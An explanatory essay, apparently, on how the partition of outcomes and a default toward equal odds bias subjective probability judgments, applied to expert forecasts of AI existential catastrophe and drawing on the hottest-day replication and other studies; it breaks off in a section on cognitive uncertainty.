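# Expert probabilities for two-way AI outcomes and the pull toward equal odds

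## What a 50% answer can mean

The equal-odds default is people's tendency, when asked how likely an event is, to start from equal probabilities for the outcomes they have in mind and adjust too little from there. The starting point is 50% for a yes/no question and 20% each for a list of five outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and surveys on subjects other than AI, such as the weather, health and share prices. The tendency is relevant to AI because forecasts of catastrophic and benign AI futures rely largely on asking people for the probabilities of events that have no track record.

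The example throughout is the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though surveys define the term in different ways. Nobody can answer by counting past cases, so a reply of 5% is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly one person expects the event given what they know. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace two ideas of uncertainty back to the origins of probability theory. Pascal and Fermat asked how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose result can differ each time people play it. Pascal's later wager on the existence of God concerned a fact that is either true or false, but that people don't know. In ordinary speech, people use "fifty-fifty" for both kinds of uncertainty, which is one reason it can be hard to interpret.

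Expert elicitation is the organised collection of judgments from people who know a field. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) describes the statistical version, in which a facilitator draws out the expert's knowledge and an analyst turns it into a probability distribution for later calculations. The elicitation protocol is the whole procedure that produces the number. It consists of the question's wording, the response scale, and any examples, follow-up questions or adjustments made afterwards.

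Every protocol also divides the future into a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, called a partition. The partition in the AI question above has two outcomes, catastrophe by 2100 and no catastrophe by 2100, so it is a two-way question. A different survey might ask people to spread 100% over five outcomes: existential catastrophe, lasting harm short of that, little overall effect, moderate benefit and very great benefit. Catastrophe is the same event in both versions, so a consistent person would give it the same probability in both.

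People often give the same event different probabilities when the possible outcomes are divided up differently, which researchers call partition dependence. The starting point is the ignorance prior, which gives each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) use the example of a competition between ten candidates. Someone who knows nothing about the candidates would give each a 1/10 chance of winning. They also show how a small change of wording can alter which outcomes people consider. Asking whether the winner scored below 50 suggests two outcomes and a starting point of 1/2. Asking whether the winner scored between 50 and 100 suggests a third outcome, a score above 100, and the starting point drops to 1/3. The second question still has a yes-or-no answer, so a question's format is only a rough guide to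 how people divide the outcomes.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, surmise that a typical respondent starts from the ignorance prior and adjusts it too little. "Surmise" is their word, and it is fair because experimenters infer the starting point from how answers shift with the partition. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a critical review, warns people who run elicitations that experts may spread probability evenly over categories, giving too little to those they think likelier and too much to the rest.

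### A linear model of the pull

A simple formula makes the size of the effect easier to see. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a psychological model in which a judgment combines two terms, the underlying support for the event and a prior belief that all members of the partition are equally likely. In its simplest form:

stated probability = (1 − w) × p + w × 1/n

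Here p is the probability the person's evidence supports, n is the number of outcomes in the partition, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the default. People report p when w = 0 and the ignorance prior, whatever their evidence, when w = 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone's evidence supports a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and that w is 0.2. The two-way question then yields 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.6%. Ten of those points come from the second term and would remain even if the evidence supported no risk. The five-way question yields 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. The two-way answer is about double the five-way answer, even though the person's evidence is the same.

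The same arithmetic lowers high estimates. The difference between the stated and the supported probability is w × (1/n − p), which is positive when p lies below 1/n and negative when p lies above it. With w still at 0.2:

| Probability the evidence supports | Two-way answer | Five-way answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 35% | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 76% |

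The 35% row differs from the others because the default raises the two-way answer and lowers the five-way answer. The equal-odds default can therefore push estimates of AI risk up or down. Anyone who claims that it inflates forecasts of catastrophe must already believe that the evidence supports a probability below 1/n, and forecasters disagree about how high the risk is.

The total probability of catastrophe depends on how outcomes are grouped as well as how many are listed. If two of five outcomes are kinds of catastrophe, say extinction and a permanent loss of human control, the default adds 4 points to each. The total for catastrophe is then 1.6% + 8%, or 9.6%, although the list still has five outcomes.

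A single value of w is unlikely to hold for everyone. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, remain susceptible to it. Other models produce a similar pull through a different mechanism. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, for example, people who have drawn few mental samples rely more on an even prior.

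### Three sources of the same number

An AI researcher who answers the two-way question with 50% may have weighed the arguments about AI systems, found them balanced and concluded that the odds are even. In the linear model, p is then 50%, and the default doesn't change the answer, whatever weight the default has.

The researcher may instead mean "I don't know". Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, began with surveys that asked people about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found an unexpected excess of answers at 50, known as a fifty blip. They attributed it to open-ended probability scales, where respondents supply their own number. According to Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, people use the phrase "fifty-fifty" to express a lack of knowledge, but the survey records it as a probability of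 one half.

Survey respondents' own explanations support this account. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people judged their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then said whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. They were more likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number. The "don't know" answers were also worse measurements, since they were less closely related to age, diseases and visits to specialists. People with little education or weak number skills gave this explanation more often, so the result may not fully apply to AI researchers.

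Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, identified uninformative answers without relying on people to admit to them. The data came from a survey that asked Americans between 1999 and 2001 about a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values the investment might have a year later, then the chance that it would exceed each of several thresholds. Someone who answered $600 and $1,100 would next be asked about a threshold of $500. Answering 50% makes little sense there, because the person has just said the value could not fall below $600. By tests of this kind, at least 65% of the 50% answers were uninformative. But 50% answers made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers that Gouret identified, and most of the others were also round numbers. An answer of 10% or 20% on AI catastrophe can be as uninformative as 50%, though it attracts less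 suspicion.

The remaining possibility is that the researcher started at the default and did not move far enough. Unlike "I don't know", the number may then be a sincere estimate. Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count* gives a clear example from a card game. The experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, dealt two to the participant and kept three. He then looked at his own hand and turned up one card that was not the ace. The chance that he held the ace was still 3/5, since he could always find such a card to show, but the median answer was 1/2. Participants had apparently reasoned incorrectly, ruling out the exposed card and treating the other four as equally likely to be the ace.

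People can also return to 50% after they have left it. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), laboratory participants repeatedly reported the probability that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues favoured a suspect, while others were equally likely whoever was guilty and so gave no reason to change the estimate. After these uninformative clues, many participants reported exactly 50%, even when they had strongly favoured one suspect. The best-fitting rule for 36.7% of participants included these resets. The share fell to 8.9% among people who heard the same story but were told plainly that there was no new information instead of being given the uninformative clues. Albertazzi and colleagues also cite an earlier urn experiment in which neutral evidence moved judgments toward 50%, and another in which people largely ignored it. None of these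 participants were forecasting AI, but the resets show that a person can report 50% despite having relevant evidence and having used it a moment earlier.

For a two-way question, the linear model gives exactly 50% only if the evidence supports 50% or w is 1. Someone with evidence for 2% and a w of 0.95 would arrive at 47.6%, and would probably round it to 50%. So an exact 50% is a sign of the default only when people have hardly moved from it, and much of the effect, if it is present, is in answers such as 11.6% that nobody would think to question.

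A 50% answer can reflect both "don't know" and the default to equal odds, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. For example, a researcher might let people express ignorance by giving a lower and an upper probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which naive judges did this, and their ranges still depended on how the possible outcomes were partitioned.

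### Why one answer cannot show which is at work

The linear model has two unknowns, the supported probability and w, so one stated probability is not enough to determine them. An answer of 11.6% to the two-way question fits a supported probability of 2% with w at 0.2, 7.3% with w at 0.1, or 11.6% with no default (w at 0).

The complement check does not detect the default to 50% either. In this check, the researcher asks for the probability that the event happens and the probability that it does not, and tests whether the two sum to 100%. The check can expose inattention or confusion, but the default adds the same w × 50% to both sides of a two-way question, so the answers can still sum to 100%. The person in the example would give 11.6% to catastrophe and 88.4% to its absence, and would pass.

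For events that resolve quickly, a researcher can gather all the occasions on which people said 50% and count how often the event happened. The AI question will resolve only once, decades from now, and a single outcome is compatible with forecasts of 2%, 11.6% and 50%. Even with a long record, if events that people put at 50% happened one time in ten, researchers would know the answers were too high but could not tell from the record whether people did not know or had failed to move from the default. The studies above all had some other check. Albertazzi and colleagues knew what the clues supported, Bruine de Bruin and Carman could compare answers with age and illness, and Gouret had each person's own stated extremes. Researchers have no agreed figure to compare with a forecast of AI catastrophe.

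Researchers therefore have to change the question to learn what a 50% answer means. A follow-up question can identify people who mean "I don't know." In 2008 the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asked respondents who had answered 50% about the stock market whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure of the chances. This separates people who judged the odds to be equal from those who were unsure, at least if they are willing to say so. It does not identify people who defaulted to 50% but believe it is their actual estimate.

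A single answer can't separate the weight on the equal-odds default from the supported probability, so the researcher has to ask about the same event under different partitions. In the illustrative example, the two-way answer is 11.6% and the five-way answer is 5.6%. In the model, this difference of 6 percentage points equals w × (50% − 20%), where w is the weight on the default, so w is 0.2. The supported probability is then (11.6% − 0.2 × 50%) / 0.8, or 2%.

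The calculation assumes that p and w stay the same across the two versions, but either might change. A longer list can remind people of outcomes they had overlooked, which changes the probability their evidence supports. Fox and Clemen considered this explanation, along with ambiguous categories and respondents' guesses about what the researcher wanted, and concluded that these could not fully account for partition dependence. Someone who sees both versions may also notice the connection and make the answers agree, so experimenters usually assign people at random to one version and compare the groups. This measures the average pull in a group, but not how much of any one person's 50% came from the default.

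## The hottest-day experiments: how wording sets the default

Researchers can compare partitions by changing only the wording of a question, without listing the outcomes. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two outcomes, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, and a default of 1/2. The second suggests seven outcomes, one for each day, and a default of 1/7, or about 14%.

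Fox and Rottenstreich called these the case partition and the class partition, but "two-way wording" and "many-way wording" are plainer names. The two are easy to mix up. Ding and Feldman, who repeated the experiments two decades later, swap the defaults for the two wordings in their introduction, though they match them correctly later in the paper.

### The original studies

Fox and Rottenstreich published only a short article, so most of the detail here comes from Ding and Feldman's reconstruction of it. The participants were all undergraduates or MBA students at American universities.

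In the first study, 94 students judged the probability of three events that few of them would know much about: that Sunday would be the warmest day at Chicago's O'Hare airport, that the University of Illinois would win a women's lacrosse title, and that General Motors would rise more than any other share in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. Students who saw the two-way wording gave higher probabilities. About 19% of their answers were 1/2, compared with 8% for the many-way wording. The many-way default, such as 1/7 for the weather, made up 19% of answers with the two-way wording and 49% with the many-way wording.

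Another possible explanation for these results is that many-way wording makes any event seem less likely. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this with a question whose many-way default is above one half. They asked 42 students whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday or at the weekend. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the many-way default is 5/7, or 71%, while the two-way default is 50%. The two-way wording lowered the average answer from 72% to 61%. The medians barely differed, at 71% and 69%, but 55% of the many-way group answered 5/7, compared with 23% of the two-way group. If many-way wording only made events seem less likely, the many-way group would have had the lower average.

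In another study, students estimated where their own score would fall within their group. Ding and Feldman did not repeat it, because the article gives almost no information about the procedure.

Fox and Rottenstreich then gave people some evidence. They told 73 students that a company would make job offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and showed them part of a recommendation letter for one applicant, K.T. The letter described her as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The wording still affected their answers. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording, for which the default is 10%.

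In the last study, students made a choice instead of giving probabilities. They could take $10 for certain, or $50 if General Motors rose more than any other share in the index that day, and some of them, drawn at random, received what they chose. Of the 74 students who saw the bet in two-way wording, 23% chose it, compared with 11% of the 70 who saw it in many-way wording. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The result also limits how strong the default toward even odds can have been. The bet would be worth $25 on average at even odds and about $1.67 at 1 in 30. Since 77% of the two-way group preferred the $10, few of them can have believed that the odds were close to even.

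### The replication, question by question

Ding and Feldman ran their replication as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection. In 2024 they recruited 603 Americans through Prolific, an online service for finding paid research participants. They randomly assigned 300 to see every question in two-way wording and the other 303 to see every question in many-way wording. Each person answered the questions from all four replicated studies, in random order, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich had used separate groups.

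Ding and Feldman had to change some details. Illinois no longer competed in the lacrosse league, so they asked about the University of Michigan and told participants that there were seven teams. They also replaced General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM.

The table gives the results for the five probability questions. In each pair of figures, the two-way wording comes first. "Near" means within five percentage points.

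| Question | Many-way default | Median answer | Share of answers near 50% | Share near the many-way default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday the warmest day | 14% | 23.75% / 15% | 19% / 11% | 34% / 48% |
| Michigan wins at lacrosse | 14% | 20% / 15% | 11% / 9% | 41% / 50% |
| IBM rises most | 3% | 10% / 5% | 10% / 8% | 41% / 41% |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 71% | 60% / 71% | 20% / 9% | 23% / 41% |
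| K.T. gets a job offer | 10% | 70% / 50% | 5% / 8% | 16% / 30% |

The weather question gave the expected result on every test Ding and Feldman ran. The weekday question gave a stronger result, and the two-way wording again lowered the answers. The lacrosse result was weaker, because the groups differed on a rank test, which compares the order of the answers, but not reliably on a test of the averages, which were 27.7% and 25.1%.

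The median answer to the job question was 50% with the many-way wording and 70% with the two-way wording, even though the two-way default is 50%. In the linear model, this can happen because both defaults are below the supported probability. The average answers, 47.5% with the many-way wording and 59.9% with the two-way wording, fit a supported probability of about 64% and a weight on the default, w, of about 0.31. Both wordings therefore lower the answer, and the many-way wording lowers it further because its default is 10%.

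In the same question, only 8% of the many-way group answered near 50%, while 30% answered near 10% and many others answered well above 50%. The group's median of 50% is therefore not a sign of the equal-odds default either, since a median can be 50% when hardly anyone thinks the odds are even.

The job question has another difficulty. One in ten is both the many-way default and the true share of applicants who will receive an offer, so the many-way wording may have worked by reminding people of a fact they had just read. Ding and Feldman similarly suggest that, across the whole set of questions, answers near the many-way default may be more common because they fit standard probability theory better. If someone knows nothing about next week's weather, 1/7 is a sensible probability that a given day will be the hottest, and much easier to defend than 1/2.

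Even with the two-way wording, no more than a fifth of the answers to any question were near one half. The wording changed this share reliably only for the two weather questions, but it changed the share near the many-way default for every question except the one about IBM. A researcher who looked only for answers of 50% would therefore have missed most of the wording's effect, and would have found none in the job question.

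Dividing the gap between the average answers by the gap between the defaults, as in the AI example, gives a rough estimate of w for each question. For the weather question, the averages were 31.9% and 26.7% and the defaults are 35.7 points apart, so w is about 0.15. It is 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.04 for IBM, 0.31 for the job offer and 0.47 for the weekday question. These values are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone adopted the list of outcomes their wording suggested. A third of the people given the two-way wording of the weather question still answered near 1/7, presumably because they had thought of the seven days on their own. But the same 603 people answered all five questions, and w still varied about tenfold, which is a good reason not to apply a value from one subject to another.

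### What failed, and how much

The question about IBM showed no reliable effect on any of the main tests. Ding and Feldman then looked separately at people who saw it first, whose answers averaged 21.9% with the two-way wording and 13.9% with the many-way wording. This difference passed a strict threshold on the rank test but not on the test of averages. People who had already answered other questions showed no sign of a difference. Earlier questions might have led them to settle on a way of answering, but Ding and Feldman concluded that any effect of order was probably very small.

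The bet result did not replicate either. In the replication, 21% of the two-way group and 24% of the many-way group took the bet, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the review file published with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, one reviewer took this as a sign that choices and stated probabilities behave differently. There are at least two other explanations. Nobody in the replication stood to win the $50, whereas some of the original students did. The bet also concerned the same IBM event that had shown no effect when people gave probabilities, so the lack of effect may be due to the event rather than to asking for a choice.

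The effects that did appear were mostly smaller than before. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It fell from 0.87 to 0.48 for the weekday question, and from a pooled 0.55 for the three questions in the first study to 0.25 for the weather, 0.15 for lacrosse and 0.08 for IBM. Only the job question came close to the original, with 0.40 against 0.47. The older figures are rough because Ding and Feldman had to estimate some of them from reported significance levels. They had also expected the original effects to be overestimated, and planned a sample large enough to detect weaker ones.

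Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful". FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry for the original article, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Both descriptions are defensible, and the difference between them can depend on one question. Under the plan, three or four successful studies out of four counted as a success, and one or two as mixed. The plan did not specify how to score a study with three questions or which statistical test to use. Ding and Feldman say openly that they, after seeing the data, chose to require two successful questions out of three and to use the rank test. On the test of averages, the lacrosse question fails, which leaves the first study with one success out of three. Only two of the four studies then succeed, a mixed result under the plan.

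The weekday result is the best evidence in the set because it appeared in both experiments, held on every test in the replication, and rules out the idea that many-way wording simply lowers answers. The evidence that wording affects what people do with money is much weaker.

### A test of the complement check

Ding and Feldman also asked each person for the probability that the event would not happen, immediately after asking for the probability that it would. Fox and Rottenstreich used such pairs only in their first study, and it is unclear from their article whether the same person answered both questions. Ding and Feldman's participants could give two answers that did not sum to 100%, so the replication is an experimental test of the complement check.

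Ding and Feldman had to depart from their registered plan, as they explain in a footnote to *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, the manuscript of the same report. They had planned to compare the "happen" answers directly with the "not happen" answers, but that comparison would show a large difference even for someone whose answers, such as 30% and 70%, are consistent. They therefore subtracted each "not happen" answer from 100% first. Someone who says 30% and 60% then has figures of 30% and 40%, and the 10-point gap is the inconsistency. Espinosa, who oversaw the peer review, accepted the change.

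In nine of the ten combinations of question and wording, the average answers for and against the event summed to between 96.7% and 102%, with no reliable departure from 100%. The exception was again the IBM question in its many-way wording, where the averages were 18.0% for the event and 75.5% against it, a total of 93.5%. Ding and Feldman say they don't know why this question is different. Some people may have thought of thirty companies when they judged IBM's chance of coming top, and of only two outcomes when they judged its chance of not coming top, which would make their two answers sum to less than 100%. Nobody has tested this explanation.

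The tests that passed matter more than the one that failed. For the weekday question, the two-way group gave average answers of 56.8% and 45.2%, which total 102%. The many-way group gave 66.9% and 32.6%, which total 99.5%. Each group's answers look consistent, yet the groups differ by more than ten points about the same event. The linear model predicts this as long as people keep the same list of outcomes for both questions.

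The check was also easy to pass, because each person saw the two questions in the same order, one directly after the other, and could get the second answer by subtracting the first from 100. The average answers can also sum to nearly 100% even if some people's answers sum to more and others' to less.

### Listing, striking out and counting

People get no new information in the hottest-day questions, but often they learn something that rules out some of the possible outcomes, as in the card game described earlier. Fox and Levav propose that people handle this in three steps, which they call partition, edit and count. People list outcomes that seem interchangeable, strike out those that the new information excludes, and report the share of the remaining outcomes in which the event happens. The equal-odds default enters at the last step, when people treat the remaining outcomes as equally likely.

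One of their problems concerns three cancer drugs, A, B and C. A regulator is about to announce which is the most effective when an independent laboratory finds that A is more effective than C. How likely is the regulator to name A?

Most people list three possible winners, cross out C and are left with A and B, which gives 1/2. The correct answer is 2/3. The same three steps lead to it if the list contains the possible rankings:

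| Step | List of winners | List of rankings, best first |
|---|---|---|
| List the outcomes | A, B, C | ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA |
| Strike out those that the test excludes | C | BCA, CAB, CBA |
| Keep the rest | A, B | ABC, ACB, BAC |
| Count those in which A is best | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The error in the shorter version is assuming that A and B are still equally likely to be the best drug once C is ruled out. If A is the best, it was certain to beat C, whereas if B is the best, A had an even chance of beating C. The laboratory's result is therefore twice as likely if A is the best, which moves the odds from even to 2 to 1 in favour of A. The error grows with the number of rivals. If A had already beaten eight other drugs and only one remained untested, the short list would still give 1/2, but the correct probability would be 9/10.

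Fox and Levav gave the problem to 129 MBA students, most of whom were taking a course in probability and statistics. When the question was about which drug was "most effective", 64% of the students answered 1/2 and 10% answered 2/3. When it was about whether A would rank ahead of both B and C, 53% answered 1/2 and 23% answered 2/3. The improvement was on the edge of statistical significance. Rewording had a much larger effect on a puzzle about the sexes of two children, where answers of 1/2 fell from 85% to 39% when the wording drew attention to both children instead of "the other child".

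The students also wrote down how they reached their answers. Across three such puzzles, 70% of those who listed outcomes gave exactly the answer they would get by striking out the ones ruled out and counting the rest. Another 22% gave the answer they would get by counting the whole list. None of the students who reported doing a formal calculation got the right answer.

In these experiments, unlike in the replication's bet, the errors carried over into choices. In the card game, the median estimate of the probability that the experimenter held the ace was the correct 60% when he turned over no cards, 50% after one and 33% after two. With a dollar at stake, the share of participants who agreed to swap hands fell from 58% to 23% to 15%.

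Fox and Levav's last study is closer to forecasting than to a puzzle with a right answer, because forecasters usually have some evidence to weigh. They told 71 MBA students that the Los Angeles Dodgers, who had the better record, would play two home games against the New York Mets. Some students estimated the chance that the Dodgers would win both games, assuming they won at least one. Others made the same estimate assuming that the Dodgers did not lose both. The assumptions are equivalent, but the first suggests thinking only about the other game, which gives a default of 1/2. The second suggests listing the four possible pairs of results and ruling one out, which gives a default of 1/3. Few students gave exactly these numbers, but 70% of answers to the "at least one" version were between 50% and 75%, compared with 44% for the other version. Students had used what they knew about the teams,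 but their answers still differed with the wording.

### From students to experts

These participants were students, visitors to a university student centre and members of an online panel, and none was forecasting in their own field. For several questions, the experimenters deliberately chose subjects that the participants would know little about. This design helps reveal the default, but the results are poor evidence of its size among people who have studied a subject for years.

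It isn't safe to assume that mathematical training or relevant evidence makes an AI researcher immune to the effect of wording. Many of Fox and Levav's MBA students had just been taught conditional probability, and most of them still answered the drug problem incorrectly. Wording also made a difference when people had a recommendation letter or a team's record in front of them.

The hottest-day experiments don't show that wording affects AI researchers to the same degree, or at all. Someone who has thought about AI catastrophe for years may already have a settled list of outcomes in mind, just as a third of the two-way group seem to have thought of the seven days regardless of the wording.

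Of the five questions, the IBM question is the most like a forecast of an unlikely event, and it gives the least support to the idea that two-way wording inflates low probabilities. With no information about the companies, the reasonable answer is about 3%. The average answer was 19.8% with the two-way wording and 18.0% with the many-way wording. Both averages are far too high, and the wording accounts for little of the excess.

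## Why judgments move toward one half

People's answers to Ding and Feldman's IBM question were far too high, and the partition explained little of the error. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that would raise low probabilities this way. In some, people start from equal odds, while in others their answers only end up closer to equal odds. Which mechanism is right affects how far off a forecast of a rare event may be and whether experts should be less prone to the error.

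### Adjusting in points or in odds

Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from the ignorance prior and adjust too little. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency of judgments to stay close to their starting point. Their suggestion doesn't specify the scale on which people adjust. In the linear model, people adjust in percentage points, but they might instead think in odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

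The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero for an even chance, negative for unlikely events and positive for likely ones. Anchoring on this scale gives:

log-odds of the stated probability = (1 − w) × log-odds of p + w × log-odds of 1/n

The symbols mean the same as in the linear model. For a two-way question the last term is zero, so the person's stated odds equal the odds the evidence supports raised to the power 1 − w. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and w is 0.2. Since 999 to the power 0.8 is about 251, the person states odds of about 1 to 251, or a probability of about 0.4%. The linear model gives 10.1% for the same evidence and w.

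| Probability the evidence supports | Linear answer | Log-odds answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 18% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 26% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 85.3% |

The linear and log-odds versions give almost the same answer at 20%, so it is hard to distinguish them with experiments on moderately likely events. At 0.1%, the linear answer is a hundred times too high and the log-odds answer is four times too high.

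The choice between the linear and log-odds formulas also matters when correcting a forecast. If someone answers 5% and w is 0.2, reversing the log-odds formula gives about 2.5%, while reversing the linear formula gives −6.25%, which is impossible. In the linear model, a person who answers 1% must have a w of 0.02 or less, so a w of 0.2 cannot describe a group in which many people give very low answers.

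A researcher could distinguish the two versions by asking about events of very different likelihood, each under two partitions. If w is 0.2, going from two outcomes to five lowers every answer by 6 percentage points in the linear version. In the log-odds version, it divides the odds by about 1.3, so an answer of 0.4% falls only to 0.3%.

### Correct reasoning with faulty recall

Answers can also drift toward one half when nobody starts there. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes a person who estimates a probability by counting remembered cases. The person counts correctly but sometimes recalls the wrong value for a case.

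Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them frosty, and misremembers each day with a probability of 10%. On average, they recall 9 of the 10 frosty days and 9 of the 90 other days as frosty, so they estimate 18%. These errors raise the estimate for a rare event because there are many more absences than occurrences to misremember.

In general, let p be the true share of cases and d the probability of misreading one. The person correctly counts a share p × (1 − d) and wrongly counts a share (1 − p) × d. Adding these gives:

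expected answer = (1 − 2d) × p + d

This is the linear formula for a two-way question, with w equal to 2d. Even a researcher who knows p therefore can't tell from two-way answers to a single question whether someone anchored on 50% or misremembered.

Costello and Watts tested their model by combining answers in a way that should cancel the errors. The table shows how this works with invented weather figures and a d of 0.1.

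| Weather on a random day | True probability | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 60% | 58% |
| Frosty | 10% | 18% |
| Cloudy and frosty | 8% | 16.4% |
| Cloudy or frosty | 62% | 59.6% |
| Frosty and not cloudy | 2% | 11.6% |

Every answer is wrong, but the answers for "cloudy" and "frosty" total 76%, and so do the answers for "cloudy and frosty" and "cloudy or frosty". Probability theory requires these two totals to be equal. Other combinations should leave a predictable error. For example, every frosty day is either cloudy or not cloudy, so the probabilities of those two kinds of day should add up to the probability of "frosty". The answers for the two kinds total 28%, while the answer for "frosty" is 18%, and the difference of 10 percentage points is d.

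In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 such pairs of weather events in Ireland. The difference between the two totals averaged 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, close to the predicted zero. Yet in 49% of cases, the same people made the logical error of rating a combination such as "cloudy and frosty" as likelier than one of its parts.

The second experiment, with 66 computer science students after exclusions, fit the model less well. Costello and Watts used two combinations that should each average zero under the model, but one averaged −3.90 and the other 3.82. They pooled the two and reported a mean of −0.01, which hides that the two averages missed zero by about four points in opposite directions.

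The predictions about leftover error did better. Four combinations should have left an error of d, and their average errors were close together. Two others should have left 2d, and their average errors were about twice as large. Students with a higher estimated d also made more of the impossible judgments, with a correlation of 0.57 for "and" combinations and 0.43 for "or" combinations. Part of these correlations is probably built in, since the same answers are used to estimate d and to count the impossible judgments.

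Costello and Watts argue that the cancellation is hard to explain if people rely on rules of thumb instead of probability theory. But any linear pull toward one half produces the same cancellation if its strength is the same for every event. Their results are better evidence against the log-odds version, in which the leftover error depends on how likely the events are. With w at 0.2, splitting a 50% event into two equal parts leaves an error of 8.7 points, while splitting a 2% event leaves 0.7. The linear version leaves 10 points either way. This evidence is still incomplete, because they averaged over nine pairs of weather events, which could hide a smaller error for the rare ones.

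Faulty recall can explain the IBM answers but not the other wording experiments. A d of about 0.17 turns a 3% chance into 19% under either wording, which is close to both observed averages. However, it is easy to fit one number by choosing one parameter. The formula does not depend on the partition, so it cannot explain why asking for the hottest day of the week raises the average answer for "a weekday" by ten points. Explaining that would require the further assumption that wording changes what people recall.

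### A few mental samples and an even prior

The Bayesian Sampler attributes the pull toward one half to a shortage of examples rather than to faulty recall. In this model, a person imagines a few possible outcomes, or samples, and counts how many include the event. Someone who imagines three futures without a catastrophe shouldn't conclude that catastrophe is impossible. The model assumes that people allow for this by combining the count with a prior that treats the outcomes symmetrically.

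The original version handled two outcomes. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* extends it to any number, M. The prior works as if the person had already counted a small amount, α, of every outcome before drawing any samples. If S of the N samples include the event:

estimate = (S + α) / (N + Mα)

For two outcomes, this prior is a Beta distribution, and for more it is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several probabilities that sum to one. With no samples, the estimate is α/(Mα) = 1/M, the ignorance prior.

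On average, S is N × p. Substituting this and separating the terms gives the linear model again, with a weight on the default of:

w = Mα / (N + Mα)

More samples make N larger and w smaller, so the pull toward 1/M weakens. The table shows the expected answers when the evidence supports 2% and α is 1.

| Samples drawn | w, two outcomes | Two-way answer | w, five outcomes | Five-way answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
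| 2 | 0.50 | 26% | 0.71 | 14.9% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 11.6% | 0.38 | 8.9% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 4.4% | 0.12 | 4.1% |
| 98 | 0.02 | 3.0% | 0.05 | 2.9% |

For the same number of samples, w is higher with five outcomes than with two, because the prior adds α for every outcome on the list. Comparing partitions to find w therefore gives the wrong result, because the method assumes that w stays the same. Someone who draws eight samples when the supported probability is 2% answers 11.6% with two outcomes and 8.9% with five. Dividing the gap by the 30 points between the defaults gives a w of about 0.09, which makes the supported probability appear to be 7.8%. Under this account, a survey could show a small effect of the partition even though the default had a large effect on every answer. The error disappears if people use a weaker α when the list is longer, but the wording experiments don't show whether they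 do.

The averages in the table also hide how much answers vary by chance. With eight samples and an event that has a 2% probability, about 85% of people would imagine no case of the event and answer 10%, while most of the others would imagine one and answer 20%. The two groups' answers would differ by a factor of two despite the same evidence.

The sampler and Costello and Watts's model differ in how much they predict answers will vary. If people read every remembered case and misread some at random, their answers should vary by the same amount for likely and unlikely events. If they draw samples, their answers should vary most for events near 50%, and the prior should keep those answers within a narrower range. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* cites four experiments that found the pattern the sampler predicts. Those results count against the simplest version of faulty recall, though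 Costello and Watts offer misread memories as only one of many possible sources of noise.

"Autocorrelated" means that each sample resembles the one before it. In the newer model, this explains why the examples in a question affect the answer. When a question about glass bottles mentions a typical kind, such as baby bottles, people start by sampling likely cases and give a higher probability. An atypical example, such as a shampoo bottle, lowers it. The prior alone can't produce this effect, which suggests that the examples in an elicitation protocol can change an answer even when the partition stays the same.

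### Doubt about one's own answer

In the accounts so far, the size of the pull has to be inferred from the answers. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) looked for a separate sign of it by asking people how much they trusted their own answers. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about whether they have made the best decision given what they know. In their model, a person works out the answer with some noise and combines the result with an intermediate default, which gets more weight when there is more noise.

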